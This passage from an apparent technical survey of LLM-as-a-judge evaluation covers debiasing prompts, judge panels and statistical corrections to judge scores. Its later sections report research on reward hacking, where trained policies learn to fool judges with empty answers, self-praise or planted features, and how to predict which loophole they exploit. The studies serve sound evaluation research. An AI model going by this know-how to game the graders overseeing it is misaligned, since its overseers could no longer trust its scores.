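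The rubric was best for safety, where the right verdict depends on a policy that the judge cannot work out by reasoning alone. The team wrote separate rubrics for each part of the benchmark. The safety rubrics defined a proper refusal and listed specific faults, such as hedging or amplifying harmful content. They also penalized refusing harmless requests, so the judge could not do well by favouring every refusal. A good rubric likewise describes specific errors in both directions. It should also be short, because Liao and colleagues found that judges apply a rule differently when it is one of many.

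### A comparison on five judges

Soumik compared several of these methods on 400 MT-Bench pairs with human preferences and about 200 pairs from LLMBar. The swap method records a tie when the judge's verdict changes with the order of the responses. The combined method does the same, with a prompt that asks for rubric scores and reasoning. Each cell gives the percentage-point change in agreement with the human labels, first on MT-Bench and then on LLMBar. A dagger marks changes that were still significant after correction for 20 comparisons.

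| Judge | Swap | Rubric | Reasoning | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.7 / −7.5† | 0.0 / +0.5 | +0.2 / 0.0 | −0.5 / −7.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.8 / −4.0 | +2.0 / 0.0 | +7.2† / +13.0† | +11.5† / +4.0 |
| GPT-4o | +1.5 / −11.1† | −1.0 / −1.5 | +0.4 / +3.0 | +0.7 / −8.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +3.0 / −6.5† | +2.2 / −8.0 | +1.0 / +4.0 | +4.5 / −13.0† |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.7 / −1.5 | +2.0 / +2.0 | +2.0 / +3.0 | +7.5† / +1.0 |

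On MT-Bench, the combined method's gains for Claude and Gemini Flash are solid. Claude's gain from reasoning was significant in a regression (p = 0.0009) but not in a simpler paired test (p = 0.004), given a corrected threshold of about 0.0028. The paper therefore counts three gains that survive correction in one place and two in another. Llama's gain from the combined method was significant only before the correction. Nothing significantly helped Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o on MT-Bench, but with 400 pairs the study could easily have missed gains of less than four or five points. The rubric alone produced no significant gain on either benchmark.

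Ties explain much of the difference between the benchmarks. The human labels on MT-Bench are ties in 24% of pairs, while every judge except Claude initially gave ties in only 3% or 4%. Swapping produces more ties, and some of them match the human labels. In LLMBar, one response in each pair is always better, so every tie is an error.

Some methods also made other biases worse. The combined method raised GPT-4o's preference for padded answers from −0.04 to 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. It also raised Claude's preference for Markdown from 0.68 to 0.73, although reasoning alone reduced it to 0.49. A user who adopts one of these prompts should repeat the matched-pair tests for other biases.

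### When a warning turns real differences into ties

Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, tested increasingly strict warnings against a preference for responses that display citations. Under an ordinary prompt, when two responses had the same content, GPT-5.5 chose the one with citations 86% of the time. The prompts had five levels:

- **Level 0** asked for the better response and allowed ties.
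- **Level 1** added that the judge should not prefer a response merely because it looks cited.
- **Level 2** told the judge to ignore citation formatting, source labels, length and polish unless they affected correctness or added necessary information.
- **Level 3** put correctness first and allowed more complete support or more specific reasoning to break a tie, but not the way a response displayed its evidence.
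- **Level 4** required a tie whenever both responses gave the same correct final answer, even if one had better support.

The team then used two sets of 100 pairs in which both responses reached the same correct answer and the weaker one displayed citations. In the first set, the difference was so slight that human annotators mostly chose a tie. At level 0, the weaker response won 50.5% of judgments on this set with GPT-5.5 as the judge, 24.5% with DeepSeek V4-Flash and 10.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. It never won at level 1 or above.

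In the second set, the weaker response left out a necessary step in the argument, and both annotators preferred the other response in 91 of the 100 pairs. The table gives the percentage of judgments in which each judge chose the better response. Nearly all the other judgments were ties.

| Level | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen2.5-14B | Gemma-3-12B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
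| 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 96.5 | 97.5 | 99.5 |
| 2 | 99.0 | 91.0 | 82.5 | 89.5 | 97.0 |
| 3 | 99.0 | 71.5 | 79.0 | 90.0 | 43.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 11.0 | 15.0 | 25.5 | 52.0 |

The collapse at level 4 happens mostly because the judges follow the prompt, which tells them to declare ties. Level 3 is more worrying because some judges declared ties even though the prompt told them to reward more complete support. The loss also varied with the task. On 50 pairs about financial data, Claude chose the better response 94% of the time at level 3, and DeepSeek only 46%.

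A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose a judge picks a winner only if one response seems better by at least 0.3 points, and otherwise calls a tie. Citations make a response seem 0.5 points better. With two equal responses, the cited one wins. If the uncited response is really 1.2 points better, it leads by 0.7 and wins. A warning that works removes the 0.5, so the equal pair becomes a tie and the better response wins by 1.2. But a warning might instead make the judge more cautious, raising the minimum lead to 0.8 and leaving the bias in place. Both pairs then become ties. Because the equal pair becomes a tie in either case, a test that uses only equal pairs can't distinguish the two effects.

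Tests with one right and one wrong answer can also miss the problem, because the difference is large enough that a more cautious judge still picks the right answer. Users need some pairs with moderate differences that people have confirmed. They should report four results together: how often the response with the irrelevant feature wins on equal pairs, how often the better response wins on unequal ones, the share of ties in each set, and the number of calls per comparison. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the level 1 warning reduced the weaker response's wins on the near-equal pairs from 10% to zero. On the pairs with a moderate difference, it kept 97.5% of correct choices and produced 2.5% ties, with one call per comparison. Level 3 removed no more of the measured bias and produced 28.5% ties.

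Zhao and colleagues also propose a method that separates the two tasks. One call converts both responses into records with fixed fields, such as the final answer, supporting facts and missing support, and omits the citations. A second call compares the records. With this method, the five judges chose the better response in 96.5% to 100% of the moderate pairs, but each comparison cost more than five times as much. Because the first call has to identify missing support, it may do much of the judging. The level 1 warning did about as well on these pairs, so it makes sense to start with a mild warning and make it stricter only if the bias remains.

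### Panels and shared errors

A panel of different judges can outvote one judge's mistake only if the others don't make the same mistake. The table shows 1,000 questions answered by three judges, each right 80% of the time.

| How the errors fall | All right | One wrong | Two wrong | All wrong | Majority right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independently | 512 | 384 | 96 | 8 | 89.6% |
| Often on the same questions for all three | 620 | 240 | 60 | 80 | 86.0% |
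| Always in pairs | 700 | 0 | 300 | 0 | 70.0% |

Errors in both of the lower rows have a correlation of 0.375 between any two judges, yet one panel is better than a single judge and the other is much worse. A common way to summarize the correlation is the effective number of votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

Here n is the number of judges and ρ̄ is the average correlation between their errors. Both panels have 1.7 effective votes. This figure measures how much independent information the votes contain but does not predict how often the majority will be right.

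In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% if judges with the same error rates had voted independently. Standard methods for weighting the votes closed at most 11% of that gap, even when they could use the correct answers. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also attributes the failure of its jury experiment to dependent votes.

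Judges from different companies are not necessarily more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) combined GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 in a panel. On 400 pairs from RewardBench, the judges' errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made their three votes equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. The majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 92% for the average judge. On 300 pairs about safety, the majority vote did worse than the average judge, at 68% compared with 71%.

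Mislabelled pairs may explain part of the correlation between judges' errors on RewardBench, because accurate judges all appear wrong when the label is wrong. If 4% of labels were wrong and each judge independently erred on 4% of pairs, the measured correlation would be about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of labels at random hardly changed the correlation among ten weaker judges, but those judges make so many errors of their own that a few bad labels matter much less.

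Adding five weaker open-weight judges to a panel of six frontier models doubled the number of effective votes on RewardBench, from 1.9 to 3.8. The panel of eleven was still slightly less accurate there than the three frontier judges from different companies (91.5%), but on the safety pairs it was slightly more accurate than those three (71.3%). These differences are small for samples of this size, so a user should test a mixed panel on their own task.

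Panels can also make a comparison between two systems look more certain than it is if each vote is counted as an independent observation, because the sample size is still the number of pairs. In one set of simulated comparisons, each with ten judges and 100 pairs, treating every vote as independent gave a significant result 79% of the time, compared with 52% when treating each pair as one observation.

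In Kohli's main test, the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time, almost as often as the panel, with about a ninth as many calls. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But the best judge was Qwen3-32B on one dataset and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another, and a user can only find it by comparing verdicts with human labels. The average judge in the main test was right only 67.5% of the time, so without labels, a panel is a reasonable protection against choosing a poor judge.

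## Correcting reported results with human labels

Better prompts and panels can reduce a judge's bias but rarely remove it. Someone who only needs an accurate average, such as a model's pass rate or win rate, can instead measure the bias and correct the average. People label a sample of responses that the judge has also scored (a calibration set), and the user estimates from it how far off the judge's average is. This corrects the reported average but not the scores of individual responses, so a policy trained against the judge still gets the same faulty rewards.

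Collecting more AI judgments can't replace human labels because it only narrows the interval around a biased estimate, as *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out.

### Using the judge's error rates

Suppose a judge passes or fails each response, and θ is the share that people would pass. Let q₁ be the judge's true-positive rate, the share of good responses it passes, and q₀ its true-negative rate, the share of bad responses it fails. The judge also passes a share 1 − q₀ of the bad responses, so its overall pass rate is

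$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Solving for θ gives the corrected rate:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

If the judge passes 70% of responses, with q₁ = 0.90 and q₀ = 0.60, the corrected rate is 0.30/0.50, or 60%. At that rate, 600 of 1,000 responses are good. The judge passes 540 of the good ones and 160 of the 400 bad ones, for a total of 700, which matches the 70% pass rate.

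Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI judges. The correction also works for win rates, with "people prefer model A" in place of "people pass the response". Ratings with several levels require a table of how often the judge confuses each level with each other level, instead of the two rates, and enough human labels for every level.

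With these error rates, the raw pass rate equals the true rate when 80% of responses are good, and is too high when fewer are good and too low when more are. It also understates differences between models, since models with true pass rates of 60% and 70% would get 70% and 75% from the judge.

The denominator, q₀ + q₁ − 1, is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. Here J is 0.5, so the correction doubles any error in p; if J were 0.1, it would multiply the error by ten.

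### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) skips the error rates. It takes the judge's mean on many unlabelled items and adds the mean human-minus-judge gap on the labelled ones. If the judge passes 70% of 2,000 unlabelled responses, and on 200 labelled responses the judge passes 71% and people pass 63%, the estimate is

$$0.70 + (0.63 - 0.71) = 0.62$$

If the labelled items are a random sample, the judge's mean should differ between the two groups only by chance. The two judge terms then cancel on average, leaving the human mean. PPI also works for ratings because it only uses averages.

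A refinement called PPI++ puts a weight, λ, on the judge's contribution:

$$\hat\theta = \bar{y}_{\text{human}} + \lambda\,(\bar{j}_{\text{unlabelled}} - \bar{j}_{\text{labelled}})$$

A weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The difference in brackets averages zero, so any fixed weight gives the right answer on average. The user picks the weight that makes the confidence interval narrowest.

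### How the labels widen the interval

The width of the interval depends on how often the judge and the people disagree. Suppose the 200 labelled responses divide like this:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People pass | 114 | 12 | 126 |
| People fail | 28 | 46 | 74 |
| Total | 142 | 58 | 200 |

The human-minus-judge gap is −1 for 28 responses, +1 for 12 and 0 for the rest, which gives it a variance of 0.194. The standard error of the PPI estimate is then

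$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{2000} + \frac{0.194}{200}} \approx 0.033$$

The same data give these results with each method:

| Method | Estimated pass rate | 95% margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge alone, 2,000 responses | 70.0% | ±2.0 points |
| People alone, 200 responses | 63.0% | ±6.7 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 61.1% | ±10.8 |
| PPI | 62.0% | ±6.4 |
| PPI++ (λ = 0.54) | 62.5% | ±5.7 |

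Using the judge alone gives the narrowest interval, but that interval excludes all the other estimates. The Rogan-Gladen interval is wider than the interval from the human labels alone, and the ordinary PPI interval is only slightly narrower. About 90% of PPI's variance comes from the 200 labelled responses, so judging 20,000 responses instead of 2,000 would reduce its margin only from 6.4 points to 6.1.

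Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, expresses the benefit of PPI++ as an effective number of human labels:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{1 - \rho^2\left(1 - \frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{N}\right)}$$

Here N_lab is the number of labelled items, N is the total number of items, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. In the example ρ² is 0.31, so combining the 200 human labels with the judge's verdicts on 2,000 other responses gives an estimate about as precise as 280 human labels would, a gain of about 80 labels. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, which in simulations gave the precision of about 1.5 times as many labels, and advises against using the judge at all if ρ² is below 0.2.

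The correction is still necessary when a judge agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, tests on raw judge scores gave the most false positives when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that many researchers call "almost perfect". This is probably because such a judge has little random noise, so even a small bias towards one system looks statistically significant.

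A judge's bias can also hide a real difference. In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, with synthetic data, a judge that favoured long text compared two versions of an interview coach on a 25-point scale. It found almost no difference (−0.08), although its agreement with human labels was 0.83. After correction with 15 human labels per version, the plainer, shorter version scored 1.43 points higher, close to the 1.5-point difference built into the data.

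### Which estimator to use

When the labelled items are a random sample of the items under evaluation, PPI++ is the better choice. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, ordinary PPI has lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction for any imperfect judge that does better than chance. They also prove that, for pass-or-fail verdicts, no standard estimator beats a well-tuned PPI++. In their simulations with 2,000 items, 20, 100 or 200 of them labelled, PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those of ordinary PPI. With a judge that was right 60% of the time on both good and bad responses, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

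They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and a tenth of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals for the win rate were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with the Rogan-Gladen correction. Each comparison had only 41 to 49 labelled votes, but the usual formula gives an interval of about 24 to 26 points from those votes alone. Using the judges therefore saved no labels in this test, which isn't surprising given that their J was between 0.14 and 0.46.

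The Rogan-Gladen correction is preferable to PPI when the labelled items contain a different mix of good and bad responses from the test items, for example because the user deliberately collected extra failures. Suppose the judge with q₁ = 0.90 and q₀ = 0.60 evaluates a model whose true pass rate is 60%, but only 30% of the labelled responses are good. The judge passes 70% of the test responses and 55% of the labelled ones. PPI subtracts the 25-point gap between the judge's and humans' pass rates on the labelled responses from 70%, giving 45%. The Rogan-Gladen correction still gives 60%, because the judge's error rates on good and bad responses are the same in both sets. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the share of good responses in simulated calibration sets.

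This correction beats human labels alone only if the judge is accurate enough. According to Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad responses must be right at least 85% of the time, even with unlimited free verdicts and a true rate of 50%. At 90% accuracy, the judge helps if the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval.

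Some users need a decision, such as whether a model's failure rate is low enough for release, rather than an estimate. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the judge's estimated error rates in a pass-or-fail test that limits the chance of a false positive.

### Dividing a labelling budget

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates how many human labels a judge can save compared with n\*, the number a study would need without one. If n\* is 200 and ρ² is 0.70, judging 400 items reduces the requirement to about 92 labels, and judging 2,000 reduces it to 65. More judging can't reduce it below n\*(1 − ρ²), which is 60 here. The user has to estimate ρ² from a pilot study, and overestimating it will leave the main study with too few labels.

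The best ratio of judged to labelled items depends on their costs. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, derive a square-root rule for this. Applied to PPI, it gives

$$\frac{n}{m} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{variance of verdicts}}{\text{variance of gaps}} \times \frac{\text{cost of a label}}{\text{cost of a verdict}}}$$

where n is the number of unlabelled items and m the number of labelled ones. With variances of 0.21 and 0.194, and a label that costs 100 times as much as a verdict, the ratio is about 10 to 1, the same as in the example. If verdicts became four times cheaper, the ratio would only double.

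Labelling some kinds of item more heavily than others may help. In one of Kim's examples, the judge predicts human ratings well on 500 items (ρ² = 0.8) and poorly on another 500 (ρ² = 0.3). The design that matches 200 human labels with the fewest labels uses 33 in the first group and 61 in the second. By Kim's formula, labelling the same share of each group would take about 101 labels, so the saving is 7%. The largest saving in Kim's comparisons was 12.9%. Unless the judge's reliability varies a lot, a simple random sample is nearly as good. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) describes a method for choosing which individual items to send to the more expensive rater, which also helps most when the judge's errors are uneven.

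For the Rogan-Gladen correction, the user has to divide the labels between good and bad responses. Lee and colleagues recommend a ratio of bad to good of roughly

$$\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-q_0}{1-q_1}}$$

With the numbers from the first example, this ratio is 0.86, or 92 bad responses and 108 good ones out of 200. The paper suggests estimating the error rates from a pilot with about ten good and ten bad responses. The user doesn't know which responses are good until someone has labelled them, so the ratio is mainly useful for choosing responses from a collection that is already labelled.

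Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels for each system under comparison and treats 15 as the minimum. With this many labels, the interval is trustworthy but wide. In the running example, PPI++ with 30 labels would have a margin of about 14 points.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for very small calibration sets. It estimates the pass rate and the judge's error rates together, and restricts the error rates to a range that is plausible given the labels. This introduces a small bias but makes the estimate vary less. The method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or about 30% with separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence.

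### Labels from an unrepresentative sample

People who check a judge's work often look only at the responses it failed. In the table of 200 responses, they would pass 12 of the 58 the judge failed. The human-minus-judge gap would then be +0.21, and the PPI estimate of the pass rate would be 91%. The Rogan-Gladen correction would give no answer, because the judge would appear to fail every good response and every bad one, which makes J zero.

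Uneven sampling is safe if the user sets each item's chance of selection in advance and never sets it to zero. Kim's method then weights each labelled item by the inverse of that chance. If people label 10% of the passes and 50% of the failures, each labelled pass counts as ten responses and each labelled failure as two. This method can't correct convenience samples because their chances of selection are unknown. A calibration set becomes outdated if the provider changes the judge.

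### Error rates that differ between models

Reusing one calibration set for several models saves labels, but it assumes that the judge has the same error rates on all of them. Suppose two models each have a true pass rate of 60%. The judge passes 90% of the good responses from either model, but 40% of model A's bad responses and 60% of model B's, perhaps because B's mistakes sound more convincing. The raw pass rates are 70% for A and 78% for B. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 60% and 76%, which doubles B's false lead from 8 points to 16.

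*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a much worse case in real data. Mistral Large judged Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject exam benchmark with known answers. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
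| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared labels | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, the correction with shared labels put the wrong model ahead by 33 points, and its interval excluded zero. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Even PPI++, which put the right model ahead, greatly overstated the lead.

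Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference in J between them, with intervals. A problem was clear from these figures in biology, but in mathematics they looked acceptable because the interval for the difference included zero, and the shared correction still produced a false winner. Close comparisons therefore need separate labels for each model. If J is near zero, the reported claim should be weaker, whichever estimator is used.

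If separate calibration sets cost too much, a small human-labelled sample from each new model can at least test whether the old calibration still holds. Landesberg and Narayan ran this test on five versions of a system. The original calibration held for three of them, but it overstated the average score of a deliberately unhelpful version by 0.31. GPT-5 provided the labels instead of humans, so the experiment shows that the test can detect a failure but doesn't measure how often a calibration fails against real people's labels.

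### Inconsistent or wrong human labels

Both estimators treat the human labels as correct. If the true pass rate is 60% and labellers mislabel a random 10% of responses, they will pass 58% of all responses (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1). With a random calibration set, both estimators then converge on 58%, and more labels from the same people make the estimate more precise without removing the error.

Systematic mistakes do more damage. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a data pipeline that recorded contract clauses as compliant whenever a particular piece of text was missing, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. An automated optimiser then deleted correct tax rules from an agent's prompt to make the agent agree with the labels. Reading a sample of labels alongside the reviewers' comments would probably have exposed the fault.

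*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that variation among human labels is not necessarily noise that an analyst should remove. If six out of ten people would accept a response, a majority vote records 1 and the average records 0.6. These lead to different pass rates, so the user should choose between them before collecting labels. PPI can use the fraction directly, while the Rogan-Gladen correction requires a yes-or-no label.

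### Tuning the judge on the labels that measure it

A user who adjusts the judge's prompt until it agrees with the calibration set can no longer use that set to measure the judge's errors. Suppose the judge's pass rate is 8 percentage points too high, but tuning has reduced the gap on the calibration set to 2 points. If the judge passes 70% of the unlabelled responses, PPI will give an estimate of 68% instead of 62%. The confidence interval will also be too narrow, because the judge now disagrees with the human labels on fewer items in the calibration set.

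In Wahi's report from September 2026, for example, the team tuned a code-quality judge's prompt on 15 software directories until its scores exactly matched the human ones 80% of the time. With the same prompt, the judge exactly matched the labels only 51.9% of the time on the full suite of 54 directories. Overfitting is a likely cause but may not explain the whole drop. Senior engineers had scored the original 15, while a model calibrated to their scores had labelled the other 39, so the standard changed along with the items. The 80% figure is also uncertain, because with only 15 items its 95% confidence interval is about 55% to 93%.

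The remedy is to split the labels at random before anyone looks at them, then tune the judge on one part and measure it on the other. Arawjo counts even informal changes as tuning, such as rewording the prompt after reading a few disagreements. If the judge does badly on the measuring part, the user can report the human labels alone, or improve the judge and measure it again on newly collected labels.

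## Training against a judge that cannot be edited

Correcting a reported average score does not change the rewards used to train a policy. Editing a reward head kept one policy from padding its answers, but that requires access to the weights. Someone training against a closed judge still controls the policy, the length of training, the rule that turns scores into rewards, and what else to measure, and the usual safeguards act on these.

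### Why training magnifies small errors

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The judge checked each response against a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. On responses from the untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited a criterion in 10.3% of its judgments, going by the majority vote of three stronger judges. All three stronger judges rejected 39% of the credits that the policy had newly gained since the previous checkpoint early in training, and 65% by the end.

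GPT-4o-mini had not changed. A policy can gain credit by meeting a criterion or by writing something the judge wrongly scores as meeting it. Once the policy has made the easy improvements, the second route probably accounts for more of the gains.

The training method can also make a small bias count as much as a large one. Most of the studies in this section use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026), GRPO samples several responses to a prompt instead of training an extra model to estimate expected rewards, as earlier methods did. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose eight responses are equally good, but the judge gives one of them an extra 0.05 points for its confident tone. After the division, that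 response gets +2.47 and the others get −0.35, exactly as they would if the bonus were 5 points.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) described over-optimisation, in which a policy trains for too long against a learned reward model and its true quality rises, peaks and then falls while the reward keeps going up. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with a closed judge and a rubric. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy on a separate medical benchmark. The policy's score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while its score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%.

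Sonnet may simply be stricter, so the gap between the two scores proves little by itself. But a constant difference in strictness can't explain why one curve falls while the other rises.

### Whether the judge or the gap sets the pace

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) compared two views of what hacking depends on. The common view is that it depends on the gap in ability between the policy and the judge, and the simpler one is that the judge's own ability matters most. Wang trained two small policies on school mathematics against eight open-weight judges, in 12 combinations. Each judge received a problem and a solution, but no reference answer, and classified the solution as correct or incorrect.

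Before training, Wang measured a judge's ability by its AUC at separating right from wrong solutions. Wang measured hacking by the fooled fraction, which is the rise in the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, divided by the largest possible rise. If a judge accepts 27% of wrong answers at first and 86% later, the fooled fraction is 0.59/0.73, or 0.81.

| Judge | Policy size | Judge's AUC | Steps to a fooled fraction of 0.3 | Fooled fraction, steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy, start and step 150 |
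| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 14 | 0.98 | 33%, 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 17 | 0.82 | 33%, 25% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 17 | 0.85 | 33%, 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 23 | 0.67 | 33%, 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 49 | 0.37 | 33%, 33% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 45 | 0.41 | 61%, 61% |

The gap is larger between the 3B judge and the 0.5B policy than between the 7B judge and the 1.5B policy. If the gap determined how quickly a judge was fooled, the 3B judge should have taken at least as long as the 7B judge to reach a fooled fraction of 0.3, but it got there about 2.6 times sooner. Across all 12 combinations, judges with a higher AUC ended up less deeply fooled (correlation −0.69, interval −0.94 to −0.14). The evidence about speed is weaker, because 12 combinations were too few to separate the effect of the judge's ability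 from that of the gap.

No combination raised the policy's average accuracy on new problems by more than four points. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger policy gained 5.4 points, so the judge was responsible for that policy's smaller gains. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance. Most of the answers that fooled the judges looked like ordinary solutions. In one that the 7B judge accepted, every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31.

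The study doesn't settle what happens when a policy is much more capable than its judge. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and that judge solved the problems about as well as the policy did. Wang cites work by Kenton and colleagues in which hacking got worse when the judge was the weaker model. The judges in this study also had at most 8 billion parameters and answered without reasoning. Even within this range, size was a poor guide to how often a judge was fooled. Three judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters ended with fooled fractions from 0.37 to 0.85. Testing a judge on right and wrong responses from the policy itself is a safer way to choose one.

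### Predicting which loophole a policy will find

A judge may have dozens of flaws, and a policy will exploit only a few of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, point out that training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy writes it and the judge rewards it. They therefore calculate each pattern's exposure before training:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times f$$

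A pattern earns about N × p × f undeserved rewards per training step, where N is the number of responses per step, p is the share of responses that show the pattern, and f is the share of those that the judge wrongly accepts. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that the policy writes 4% of the time and the judge accepts 30% of the time earns about 3.1 undeserved rewards per step. A pattern with rates of 1% and 90% earns only about 2.3, although it would look three times as dangerous in a test of the judge alone, which measures only f.

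The team tested this on mathematics problems with 14 patterns of empty answer that earlier researchers had found to fool judges. Their small policy almost never wrote such answers unprompted (19 times in 174,760 responses), so they first fine-tuned it on data that included them in different amounts. The policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 of 36 training runs with seven judges. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The pattern the judge accepted most often came first in six, and the one the policy wrote most often came first in two. Exposure also predicted the correct pattern in six further runs with only two planted patterns each.

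All the exploitation in the main runs happened on hard problems. Vulnerable judges accepted only 19% to 23% of early responses to these problems, so an accepted empty answer scored well above its group's average and received about 2.6 times as much reinforcement as it would have on an easy problem.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in the judge instead of patterns in the policy. The reward was an ordinary judge's score plus 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature. Because the team recorded the two parts separately, they could tell when the policy began to chase the bonus. They tried four features on two tasks with a 4-billion-parameter policy, which exploited the feature in six of the eight runs:

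| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Following instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Following instructions | A set format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health questions | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health questions | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

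The odds ratio covers the first 60 steps and compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful responses. A value below 1 means the feature was more common in unsuccessful ones. Self-praise had the lowest values, so ordinary training discouraged it at first, and the policy took hundreds of steps to find the bonus. A short trial run can therefore miss a serious bias in the judge.

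The policy's abilities also affected how quickly it adopted a feature. After discovering the set format, the policy adopted it more slowly than the other features. When the team asked the untrained policy for each feature, it produced the set format only 66% of the time and each of the others at least 95% of the time.

A user who can see only a closed judge's outputs can still estimate how vulnerable it is to exploitation. The user samples responses from the starting policy, collects those that the judge wrongly rewards, and groups them by what they have in common. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 responses for each set of problems, about 5% of the number in one training run. This method predicts only the first loophole that the policy will exploit. In several runs, a second pattern that the judge accepted more often later replaced the first.

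### How an unbiased scorer can amplify a bias

A reward model can show no sign of a bias on matched pairs even though best-of-N sampling with that model amplifies the bias. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a policy whose good responses tended to mention "AI" repeatedly and whose poor ones did not. They tested four outside reward models on pairs with similar content that differed mainly in the keyword, and also looked at how the models scored the policy's own responses during best-of-N sampling.

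| Reward model | Pairs in which it preferred the keyword | Mean score in best-of-N, with keyword | Mean score in best-of-N, without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward | 24.2% | −6.34 | −37.4 |
| SARM | 13.8% | −0.10 | −0.19 |
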